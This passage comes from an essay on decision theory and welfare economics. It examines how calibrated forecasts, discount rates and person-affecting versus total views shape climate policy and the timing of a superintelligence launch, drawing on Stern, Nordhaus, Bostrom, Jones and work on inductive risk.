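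With more policies, the proof runs by contradiction. Suppose the minister expects some policy to do better than whatever the forecaster would choose. Total trust then implies that the forecaster would expect this too on at least one set of probabilities she might hold, which is possible if she is unsure which probabilities are the expert ones. Let t be the largest such expected advantage across all the policies and all the sets of probabilities the forecaster might hold. Her estimate of that policy's advantage can reach t only if the policy is her favourite, since otherwise her estimate for her favourite would be larger than t. But if it is her favourite, she chooses it, and its advantage over her choice is zero. On learning that the forecaster's estimate is at least t, the minister would therefore expect an advantage of zero, whereas total trust requires her to expect at least t, which is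 positive.

The condition has to cover every quantity because Dorst and colleagues found a counterexample to an earlier proposal that covered only the probabilities of events. In it, the minister gives three possible states probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. A bet pays 29 in the first, −3 in the second and −13 in the third. The forecaster's probabilities depend on the state, but she expects to gain from the bet in all three, by 6.9, 0.3 and 0.6 respectively, so she would always take it. The minister expects to lose 0.26 on it. Yet he passes the earlier test for every event, because when she is confident of something, he is too. A policy's value also depends on a weighted sum of outcomes, so trusting a forecaster about each event is not enough to justify relying on her calculation of that sum.

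Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the forecaster's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. This is the best argument for commitment, because someone who expects the model to be more accurate on every such measure, but still prefers to decide on their own hunches, is choosing a method they expect to lead to worse decisions.

But ordinary trust usually falls short of total trust. Suppose the minister thinks a forecaster is excellent except that events she calls 99% likely happen only 90% of the time. He can follow her in most decisions, but not in one that depends on whether a dam has at least a 95% chance of holding. Decisions about catastrophes often depend on differences of a few percentage points at the extremes. The theorem also shows only what follows from totally trusting a forecaster, not whether anyone has good reason to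 do so.

### Acting on calibrated forecasts

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, present a parallel theorem about users who must base their actions on a forecast alone. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as predicted, then treating them as the true probabilities does at least as well on average as any other way of using them, whatever the user's payoffs. Only perfectly calibrated forecasts have this property for every user.

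If it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, the best single action for those days is the best action for a 30% chance of rain. The same is true for every other forecast. But if it rains on half of the days with a 30% forecast, someone who should cover things whenever the risk is above 40% will trust the forecast and wrongly leave them uncovered.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) divides this benefit into two parts. Users' average losses match what the forecasts led them to expect ("no surprises"), and no reinterpretation of the forecasts, such as reading every 30% as 50%, would have lowered those losses ("no regrets").

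These guarantees apply only when comparing decision rules that use nothing but the forecast. Two calibrated forecasters can disagree about tomorrow, one giving a 60% chance of rain and the other 30%, because each is right on average over a different set of days. A farmer who should cover their crops when the chance is above 40% would get opposite advice from the two, and knowing that both are calibrated can't commit the farmer to both actions.

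Other information can also override a calibrated forecast. Suppose a medical model gives a group of patients a 20% risk of disease, and 20% of them develop it. The risk could still be 15% for nine-tenths of them and 65% for the tenth with a certain medical history. A doctor who would treat any risk above 50% and knows the patients' histories should treat that tenth. Gopalan and Hu describe a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires calibration within many groups at once, but it protects users against miscalibration only in the groups that someone thought to check.

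### When calibration is only partial

Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, and the data needed to calibrate them grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) examines how a cautious user should act on a weaker guarantee. The user chooses the decision rule with the best worst-case result across all the patterns of true frequencies that the guarantee allows.

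If the forecast comes with no guarantee, this user ignores it and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. If the forecast is fully calibrated, the user acts on it as it stands. Between these extremes, the best rule is usually to act on a probability shifted from the forecast towards whatever would hurt the user most.

The adjustment disappears well before calibration is perfect. The forecasts only need to be decision calibrated, meaning that they are right on average across all the cases in which they lead the user to take the same action. Suppose a farmer covers the crops whenever the chance of frost is above 30%, and hears forecasts of 40% and 80% equally often. If frost follows the first 20% of the time and the second 100% of the time, both forecasts are wrong, but they average 60% and so does the frost. A farmer who knew this would leave the crops uncovered after a forecast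 of 40%. A farmer who knows only that the average is right can't tell which forecasts are too high and which are too low. Frost might follow the 40% forecasts far more than 40% of the time, so covering the crops is the safest response.

This result is weaker than the one for full calibration, because acting on the forecast is best only for someone who guards against the worst case. It also depends on the user. A farmer with a threshold of 50% responds differently to forecasts of 40% and 80%, so the forecasts are not decision calibrated for that farmer. In experiments with a small neural network and two datasets, Kiyani and colleagues compared acting directly on predictions with a more cautious rule. The cautious rule did better when they changed the data in ways that preserved the partial guarantee, and only slightly worse when they left the data unchanged.

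Another way to deal with imperfect forecasts is to measure how much harm they can do. The calibration decision loss, which Gopalan and Hu discuss, is the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain, on average, by reinterpreting the forecasts instead of taking them at face value. If g is the average gap between a forecast and how often the event happens when that forecast is given, the loss lies between g² and 2g. For an average gap of five percentage points, that is between 0.0025 and 0.10.

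The range is wide because the harm depends on where the errors fall. Suppose a forecaster always gives an event a 50% chance and it happens 55% of the time. Someone who guesses that it won't happen is right 45% of the time instead of 55%, a loss of 0.10. Now suppose the forecasts are spread evenly from 5% to 100%, and each is five points too high. Only forecasts just above a user's threshold lead to the wrong action, so the loss is about 0.0025.

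Nobody can reliably estimate this loss from a finite record. If 1,000 forecasts are all slightly different numbers, each number has only one outcome to check it against. In hindsight, a user could reinterpret every forecast as 0% or 100% to match its outcome, which would make even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look bad. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure can both limit the loss of every user who acts on the exact forecasts and shrink to zero as a calibrated forecaster's record grows.

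Their solution is to change how people use forecasts. If users first round them to a sensible precision, each rounded value covers many outcomes. An older method of this kind sorts 1,000 forecasts into roughly ten bands, and Bairaktari and colleagues' new measure has a smaller sampling error, close to the lowest possible. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues instead allow only reinterpretations that never reverse the order of two forecasts. These can correct overconfidence, for example by turning 90% into 80% and 10% into 20%. But they can't make full use of a forecaster if it rains more often on her "40%" days than on her "60%" days.

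Either way, the evidence has to come from a long record, which a one-off event can't supply. The arrival of the first superhuman AI researcher is a one-off event, so a person has to judge whether to give a forecast of its date total trust or something less.

### Why the payoffs remain the user's own

Neither total trust nor calibration determines what people should want. In Dorst and colleagues' theorem, an option's payoff is its value to the person who defers. They compare deference to a power of attorney, whose holder is supposed to act for the client. A forecaster who chose a policy by her own values would exceed that authority.

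Meteorologists illustrate the point with the cost-loss rule, which also governed the choice between a pill and a gruelling treatment. If protection costs C and prevents a loss of L from an event with probability p, it is worth having when

p > C / L

Suppose two farmers completely trust a forecast that gives a 30% chance of frost, and each has a crop worth 100 that frost would destroy if left uncovered. The expected loss is 30, so a farmer who can cover the crop for 10 should do it. If covering the crop would cost the other farmer 40, that farmer should take the risk. The second farmer's trust in the forecast is a reason not to cover the crop, since covering it would make sense only if the chance of frost were above 40%.

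The two farmers disagree only when the forecast lies between 10% and 40%. Above 40%, both should protect, so a defender of commitment can fairly say that a high enough forecast overrides many differences in payoffs. But a rise from 45% to 90% changes neither farmer's decision. Likewise, a more precise date for AI's arrival helps only people whose decision it could change. The forum post *enough about ai timelines we already know what we need to* makes the related complaint that people choosing projects fixate on the median arrival date, as if work unfinished by then would count for nothing, and so neglect both the good a project does along the way and the chance that AI arrives later.

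The rule also assumes that protection works. If covers save only a quarter of the crop's value, the first farmer would pay 10 to avoid an expected loss of 7.5. And it assumes that both farmers care about average results. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) explains that a risk-averse person may instead choose the action that guarantees the best result with, say, 90% certainty. The second farmer would then pay the 40, because the 30% chance of losing 100 exceeds the 10% that this criterion ignores.

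Calibrated forecasts also differ in how much they are worth to each user. If frost comes in 30% of years, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by announcing 30% every year, by announcing 55% in half the years and 5% in the rest, or by always knowing whether frost is coming. The two farmers' average yearly costs are very different under the three:

| Forecast | Covers cost 10 | Covers cost 40 |
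|---|---|---|
| 30% every year | 10 | 30 |
| 55% in half the years, 5% in the other half | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| 100% before a frost, 0% otherwise | 3 | 12 |

A farmer who already knows the long-run rate of frost gains nothing from the first forecaster, whose forecast never changes. Acting on that forecast as if it were true is still the best way to use it, but only because a constant number has no better use. The third forecaster saves the second farmer 18 a year and the first only 7, so the value of better information also depends on the payoffs.

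### Trust limited to one question

Dorst and colleagues point out that people defer to weather forecasters about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. They call this local trust, and define trusting a forecaster about tomorrow's weather as preferring to use her probabilities for every decision whose payoffs depend only on tomorrow's weather.

Local trust can leave room for a person's own judgement even on the question it covers. Suppose a minister thinks a flood is 50% likely. He expects the forecaster to announce either 30% or 70%, with equal probability. He believes she is too timid, and that floods follow 10% of her low forecasts and 90% of her high ones. A flood would cost 100 and protection costs 60. If the minister acted on his own 50%, he would go without protection, at an expected cost of 50. If he acted on the forecaster's probabilities, he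 would protect only after a forecast of 70%, which lowers the expected cost to 35. Acting on her probabilities is also at least as good as acting on his 50% for any other costs, so he totally trusts her about the flood.

But if protection costs 80, neither the minister's 50% nor her 70% justifies it, so his expected cost is 50 whichever he uses. He can do better by correcting her forecast. He reads her 70% as 90%, so he protects whenever she announces it, and his expected cost falls to 45. He can therefore prefer her probabilities to the ones he held before hearing them without being committed to adopting hers unchanged.

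If the minister trusted the forecaster about everything, and she was sure of her own expertise, he would have no such room. Such global trust would also cover a bet on the flood that is cancelled unless she announces 70%. The outcome of that bet depends on her forecast as well as on the flood, and the minister would rather decide for himself whether to take it.

Someone can therefore trust the AI Futures Project about when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive and let its probabilities settle any bet on the date. But the payoffs of a pause also depend on how rivals would respond and on the delay's benefits and harms. The forecasters may deserve trust on some of those questions too, but trust on each needs its own grounds. As the three-state bet shows, even trusting their probability for every separate event would not be enough, because a decision about a pause depends on the expected payoff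 of all the outcomes together.

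## How one forecast supports opposite policies under different welfare judgements

A farmer deciding whether to cover a crop can look up the prices of the crop and the covers, but a government choosing a climate or AI policy has to weigh gains for some people against losses for others, many of them not yet born. Economists disagree about whether any market supplies prices for weighing these gains and losses. The welfare function is the rule for weighing them, and it is the fourth premise in the argument from a model to a policy. Changing the welfare function can reverse the recommended policy even if the forecast stays the same.

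### What a trillion dollars of future damage is worth today

Economists compare costs at different dates by discounting. At a rate of 3%, as *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) explains, £103 a year from now is worth £100 today. Climate economists usually get the rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, the philosopher who measured belief by readiness to act:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. As in Nordhaus's DICE model, ρ is the rate at which welfare is discounted merely for coming later. η measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. When consumption grows by g a year, the value of an extra dollar falls by ηg a year, and adding ρ gives r.

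Nicholas Stern's review of climate economics for the UK government, published in 2006, set ρ at 0.1% and η at 1. Nordhaus preferred 1.5% and 2. Suppose both accept a forecast that consumption will grow by 2% a year and that warming will do $1 trillion of damage in 100 years. With continuous discounting, the damage is worth $1 trillion × e^(−100r) today:

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
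| η | 1 | 2 |
| Discount rate r | 2.1% | 5.5% |
| Value of the damage today | $122 billion | $4 billion |

A programme that would prevent the damage for $50 billion is a bargain at Stern's rate and a waste of money at Nordhaus's. (Stern's actual average rate was about 1.4%, because he expected growth of only about 1.3%.)

η matters more here than ρ, although most of the argument has been about ρ. After a century of 2% growth, people will be 7.4 times as rich. Stern's η makes a dollar worth 1/7.4 as much to them as to people today, and Nordhaus's makes it worth 1/55. Combining Stern's ρ with Nordhaus's η values the damage at $17 billion. So someone who thinks it wrong to give future people less weight could still reject the $50 billion programme, on the grounds that it takes money from poorer people to help richer ones.

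Stern defended his low ρ on ethical grounds, arguing that a person's date of birth is no reason to count their welfare for less. He set ρ at 0.1% rather than zero only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. He also held that ignoring either the ethics or the risks, including the risk of catastrophic warming, would considerably weaken the case for strong action.

Stern's critics agreed that his conclusions depended heavily on his ethical judgements. Nordhaus, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Nordhaus on the "Stern Review"*, argued that Stern's radical conclusions came from a near-zero discount rate and not from any new economics, science or modelling. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, also thought that Stern's formal model relied mainly on a very low discount rate.

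Nordhaus tried to show that the low rate leads to absurd results. In an example reproduced in the Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs Stern*, scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. He calculated that, with Stern's assumptions, it would be worth paying 15% of the world's consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove it. The sum is so large because the losses never end and a ρ of 0.1% barely discounts them. At that rate, welfare a thousand years away keeps more than a third of its weight.

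But high discount rates give odd results too. Suppose the world economy produces $100 trillion a year and grows by 2% a year, and that four centuries from now something will destroy 1% of one year's output. At a discount rate of 5.5%, preventing that loss is worth about $830,000 today. Both examples use constant rates over periods far longer than anyone can forecast growth, so neither settles what rate to use for the next century.

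### Whether market rates avoid the value judgement

Nordhaus chose ρ and η so that the formula would match the return that investors actually earn, not by deciding how much future people matter. If capital earns 5.5%, $50 billion invested now will grow to about $12 trillion in a century, twelve times the trillion dollars of damage. Spending the money on preventing the damage would then leave the people it was meant to help worse off than investing it would.

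This is a good argument if someone will invest the money, leave it alone for 100 years and give it to the people whose land has flooded. A government that rejects the programme may well cut taxes instead, and taxpayers may spend most of what they gain. In that case the choice is between consumption now and damage later, and the return on capital does not determine how to weigh them.

In *Philosophy protects the climate*, the philosopher and former economist Broome argues that taking values from markets is itself an ethical theory. He thinks Nordhaus and Weitzman, who insisted on this method, failed to recognize that they were relying on one. He also considers it a bad theory for judging climate policy, because future generations do not trade in today's markets. In his view, even if policy should follow people's preferences, it should not follow only those of people alive now.

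A modeller who only wants to predict can use observed behaviour without making that judgement. To forecast how much people will save, the modeller needs values of ρ and η that fit their past saving. But using the same values to rank emissions policies assumes that governments ought to weigh future people as savers weigh their own future. A defender can reply that officials in a democracy should apply their citizens' values instead of their own, which is reasonable but is still a judgement about what officials ought to do. The reply also leaves open which behaviour reveals the relevant values. Someone who wants a 5.5% return on a pension is trading their own consumption at 40 against their own at 70, and may weigh flood damage to a stranger's house in 2126 quite differently.

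Market returns don't determine ρ and η uniquely. With 2% growth, a rate of 5.5% fits Nordhaus's pair, but also ρ = 3.5% with η = 1, and ρ = 0.1% with η = 2.7. If growth slowed to 0.5%, the three pairs would give rates of 2.5%, 4% and about 1.5% respectively. A modeller has to choose among them on other grounds, and the choice affects policy most in a future where climate damage has held back growth.

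The right return to use is also uncertain, because shares earn more than safe government bonds and nobody knows what either will earn over a century. Weitzman thought economists were much less sure of the right rate than they had assumed. This uncertainty strengthens the case for action. If the return on capital is equally likely to be 2.1% or 5.5% for the whole century, the trillion dollars of damage is worth $63 billion today, the average of $122 billion and $4 billion, so the $50 billion programme passes. A single rate of about 2.8%, much nearer the lower figure, would give the same value.

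Broome's other examples concern people alive today. Many economists value a person's life by what that person would pay to reduce their risk of dying, and poor people can pay less. According to Broome, the US Environmental Protection Agency values American lives 35 times as highly as Bangladeshi ones when it estimates the harm from greenhouse gases, and deaths make up more than half of that estimate. Suppose a model predicts that warming will kill 100 Americans and 3,500 Bangladeshis. Each country accounts for half of the loss under the agency's method, but Bangladesh accounts for 97% of it if all lives count equally.

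Poor people pay less for safety because they need the money more, not because their lives are worth less to them. Economists can correct for this with distributional weights, which count a dollar as worth more when it goes to someone poorer. η already does this between generations. Anyone who discounts future damage because later generations will be richer, but values a dollar equally in Bangladesh and the United States, needs to explain why differences in wealth matter between generations but not between countries. This commitment comes from the need to keep two welfare judgements consistent, not from trust in the climate model.

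Climate policy also affects who is born, since it changes when people have children and with whom. If only total well-being matters, creating a happy person is as good as adding the same amount of happiness to existing lives. Many people instead agree with the philosopher Jan Narveson, who was in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Broome thinks climate economists have entirely missed the question of whether creating happy people counts as a benefit. Ruth and Tomas disagree about AI policy because they answer this question differently.

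### Launching superintelligence for people now alive

In the 2026 paper that supplied Tomas's figures, Bostrom adopts what philosophers call a person-affecting view, meaning one that considers only the interests of existing people. He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Let L₀ be people's average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence, L₁ their life expectancy after a successful launch, and p the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

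(1 − p) × L₁ > L₀, or p < 1 − L₀/L₁

With L₀ = 40 years and L₁ = 1,400 years, the threshold is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At 97%, each person would have a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years, or 42 years on average. This extreme result depends on a medical forecast as well as a welfare judgement. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

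The next model allows for waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Each year of waiting, about one person in 40 dies of ordinary causes and misses the chance of a very long life. The best time to launch is when this loss equals the gain from another year of research. Bostrom's formula gives these results for a launch that would start with a 50% chance of killing everyone:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
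|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

In the second row, when the risk has fallen to 32%, another year of research would cut it by about 1.6 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and each would have had a 68% chance of surviving the launch, so waiting would lose 1.7 points. The small remaining difference is the value of the ordinary year they would have lived. Slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress favours a fairly early one because the work is soon done.

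Discounting has the opposite effect here from its effect on climate policy. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the best wait in the second row rises from 8.8 years to 15.3, and the launch carries a 23% risk. This is because discounting greatly reduces the value of the centuries of extra life but hardly reduces the weight given to the danger of dying at the launch. But if life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the best wait falls to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner. Bostrom also considers people who value 1,400 years of life less than 35 times as much as 40 years. They should wait somewhat longer.

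Existing people also have conflicting interests, which an average hides. Under the same formula, again with a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is immediately for someone with 10 years left to live, but almost 15 years from now for someone with 60. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so a welfare function that gives extra weight to the worst-off would bring the date forward. The date would move back on the view that a life is already full at about 70 and more years add little, because the old would then have little to gain from a launch and the young would have a great deal to lose. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that long lives now lose their appeal mainly because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

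His more elaborate models separate the time before anyone can build superintelligence from any pause before using it. He assumes that safety research would go fastest just after a finished system exists, since researchers could then study the system and use it to help them. Under that assumption, the best policy is often to reach the finished system quickly and then pause for months or a few years. The assumption is plausible, but nobody has measured how fast such research would go, and the best length for the pause depends heavily on that speed.

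### Counting people who do not exist yet

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) makes the best-known argument for putting safety before speed. Bostrom estimated that the stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support about 10²³ people at a time, so each second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion possible lives. He still put safety first because galaxies last for billions of years, and a disaster that ended humanity would lose all of that time, while a delay would lose only a small part of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years. Bostrom concluded that someone who wants to maximise total well-being should accept a delay of more than ten million years to lower the risk of such a disaster by one percentage point.

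By the same arithmetic, Ruth's ten-year pause gives up at most one part in 100 million of a billion-year future, so it would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk by only slightly more than that. She expects it to lower the risk by ten percentage points.

Bostrom considered Tomas's view in the 2003 paper, in a section on person-affecting utilitarians, who want current people to survive long enough to enjoy advanced technology. Bostrom wrote that they would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a species-destroying catastrophe, and that they should care more about speed. The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because they differ on whose welfare counts.

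Ruth's answer doesn't depend on those astronomical numbers. Waiting shortens each living person's life expectancy by about 130 years and raises humanity's chance of survival by ten percentage points. If everyone counts equally, waiting is better as long as survival would lead to more than 130/0.1 = 1,300 years of future people's lives for each person alive now. One more generation of the same size, with lives of 1,400 years, would be enough. If Tomas expected ten such generations, he could support an immediate launch only if he gave each future person less than about 9% of the weight of a living one.

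### How much risk faster growth is worth

The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers consumption as well as length of life. In his first model, running an advanced AI for a year raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what a person consumes in a year. For them, the expected loss from another year of AI is 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so the risk is worth taking. As people get richer, the value they place on a year of life rises relative to their consumption, and they should stop running the AI when it reaches ten times what they consume in a year.

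When people should stop running the AI depends on how fast an extra dollar loses its value as they get richer. Jones calls this rate γ, which is η in the Ramsey rule. If γ is 1, the value of life rises so slowly that people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, the risk costs them 12% of consumption from the beginning, and they should never start.

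Stern's η therefore supports a very bold AI policy, while Nordhaus's higher η supports a much more cautious one. A higher η makes people less willing to give up money for a future that will be richer anyway, and also less willing to risk their lives to get richer. Neither man chose his value with extinction in mind, but anyone who uses a low η to argue for cutting emissions should either accept what it implies about AI or explain why the two cases differ.

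Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction, which people face once, at the moment they adopt the AI. Adopting it raises growth from 2% to 10% a year and may also halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. The highest risk worth taking is then:

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
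| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, consumption can raise welfare only up to a limit. If γ is 2, even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich at once would justify a risk of only 7.1%. Longer life has no such limit in the model, and it directly offsets the danger of death, so the figures in the last column are much higher. Much of the apparent disagreement between Jones's cautious results and Bostrom's bold ones comes from this difference between higher consumption and longer life.

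Discounting the future less can lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, and γ is 2, less discounting lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. Jones explains that future generations would live longer too, and a planner who hardly discounts the future counts nearly all of those extra years. Part of the increase comes from population growth, because he holds the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. But in a simpler example with a constant number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan still justifies a risk of up to 50%.

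This differs from *Astronomical Waste*, where caring about the future meant putting safety first, because Jones compares using the AI with never using it. In that comparison, turning the AI down deprives every later generation of a longer life. Someone who can wait until the AI is safer loses only the benefits it would have brought in the meantime, and Jones mentions that delay may be best while the risk can still fall. Ruth can therefore accept his calculation and still want her pause.

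### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström strongly criticised Bostrom's 2026 paper for leaving out future generations and for measuring what is good for people without asking what they want. Most people care what happens after their death, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom allows that people who care about their grandchildren might prefer a later launch, but he thinks they are roughly offset by people who care about their parents and might prefer an earlier one. Häggström points out that this still concerns only people alive today.

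Häggström also thinks nobody should take such a risk with everyone's life without asking them, and he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. This objection doesn't depend on any particular welfare function. A patient may refuse an operation that would raise their life expectancy, and a surgeon who operated anyway would wrong them even if the surgeon was right about the life expectancy. Someone can therefore accept Bostrom's forecast and his way of counting lives and still reject an early launch because people haven't consented to it.

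Online commenters also objected to how the model treats death. It gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for a certainty that 97% of people die while the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would call the second option monstrous. The commenters added that the first is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future, because it would probably leave no one alive. Bostrom replied that 97% is only the point at which life expectancy stops rising, and that he never called such a risk acceptable. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These are good replies, but they rely on moral considerations outside his simple model, so they also count against using its threshold to guide policy.

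Bostrom's general defence is that he was working out what one moral view implies, and he would not endorse that view as the whole truth. He can also point to the paper's disclaimer about policy, which he backs with a list of ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing research into secret military projects or turning into a permanent ban. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom promote a reckless policy without answering for it.

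Bostrom is right that his conclusions hold only for someone who shares his welfare function and his assumptions about what a delay would do. But he also offers a practical summary, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to slow down before full deployment. A policymaker who remembered only that phrase would have a recommendation without the moral assumption behind it. A government likewise omits a moral assumption when it quotes an optimal carbon tax without mentioning η.

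### Policies that rank best on every welfare function

Someone who thinks that trusting a model commits one to its policy conclusions can accept all of these reversals and reply that the cases were chosen to produce them. When a policy ranks best on every serious welfare function, choosing it mostly requires an accurate forecast, not agreement on ρ, η or the moral status of future generations.

Ruth and Tomas disagree about a pause because halving the risk from 20% to 10% takes ten years. If it took one year, waiting would raise Tomas's figure from 1,120 expected years to about 1,230, and he would want to wait too. On his assumptions, he would support any pause that halves the risk in less than about five years. A reliable forecast of how fast safety research would go could therefore settle whether to pause, although Ruth would still want a longer pause than Tomas would. Both also have reason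 to support anything that speeds up the research without causing a delay.

Climate experts seem to agree more than the debate over Stern suggests. Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, surveyed philosophers and found strong support for a discount rate of 2%, which most economists also back. When they put the experts' views on discounting into an updated version of DICE, the emissions paths were in line with the United Nations' climate targets. Only 29 philosophers, all with expertise in discounting, took part, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. Still, people who disagree about the ethics can evidently reach similar policies. Heal (2008), in *Climate Economics*, reviewed the debate after Stern for conditions sufficient to justify strong action.

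*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives the clearest example for AI. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. In the paper's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in about ten years, safety spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Someone who cares nothing for future generations should then want to spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk. Valuing one future generation raises the figure to 29.5%.

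Jones also ran ten million simulations that varied the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. When he placed no value on future generations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in a third of them, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. When he included one future generation, the share of runs where the best level was zero fell to 15%. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is far above current spending, and 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

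So two people who disagree completely about future generations can often agree that a government should spend much more on AI safety, and someone who disagrees should usually be able to say which factual assumptions they reject. They might think that the risk is closer to 0.1%, or that researchers would not know what to do with the money. However, Jones kept γ at 2 in these calculations, so they don't cover every view about the value of money. The two people may also agree only on a minimum. In his main case, a selfish person who accepts the model's factual assumptions should support spending 15.8% of GDP, but the case for raising that to 29.5% depends on caring about people who have not been born.

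## Value judgements made while the model is built

The disputes over discounting and future generations took a finished forecast as given. Modellers supplied the probabilities, and Ruth, Tomas, Stern or Nordhaus supplied the values. Many philosophers of science think this division is too simple, because scientists have to make value judgements to produce the probabilities. If so, people who trust a model may already have accepted some of its makers' values, which would strengthen the case that trusting a model commits them to its policy conclusions.

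These philosophers reject the value-free ideal, the view that moral, political and other social values should play no part in deciding which hypotheses the evidence supports. Under this ideal, such values may still influence what scientists study and how people use the results. Elliott writes in *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* that most philosophers of science now reject it. Stamenkovic (2023) cautions in *Straightening the 'Value-Laden Turn'* that philosophers who don't write regularly on the subject may disagree.

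### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic argument against the ideal. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. Scientists therefore make ethical judgements as part of their job. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

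Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Let F be the harm of wrongly accepting that a batch is good and R the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Accepting has the lower expected cost when the probability that the batch is good satisfies

p > F / (F + R)

If poisoning patients is 99 times as bad as throwing away a safe drug, the drug should be accepted as safe only when the probability that it is safe reaches 99%. The threshold for accepting a batch of buckles is 50% if selling bad ones is exactly as bad as scrapping good ones.

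Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. The physicist Hans Bethe investigated whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere and found the probability infinitesimally small, according to Douglas in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, but somebody still had to decide that it was small enough.

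### Reporting only probabilities

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, and neither accept nor reject it. A doctor might give a batch of polio vaccine to children, and a vet might give the same batch to pet monkeys. Suppose tests make it 95% probable that the batch contains no live virus, and the formula sets a threshold of 99% for the doctor and 80% for the vet. The vet should then use the vaccine, but the doctor should not. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis will mislead one of them, but a scientist who reports 95% lets both decide correctly.

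Rudner had already answered this in 1953. He argued that fixing the probability at 95% amounts to accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey replied that it is not scientists' job to accept any hypothesis, including one about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal to it. He also conceded that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving their probability.

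Jeffrey's response works for an ideal reasoner, whose 95% is her degree of confidence. Parker and Winsberg (2017) point out in *Values and evidence* that real scientists can be unsure which probability their evidence supports. A scientist who finds anything from 93% to 97% defensible might publish 93% out of caution. Her values have then affected the number, as Rudner said they would. But her choice matters only to users whose thresholds lie between 93% and 97%, so reporting probabilities greatly reduces the influence of a scientist's values, even if it doesn't remove it. Hatchwell has recently renewed the defence of Jeffrey's reply in *Individual values and inductive risk*, arguing that letting inductive risk bring values into science conflicts with principles of science ethics.

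### Values as a standard and values as evidence

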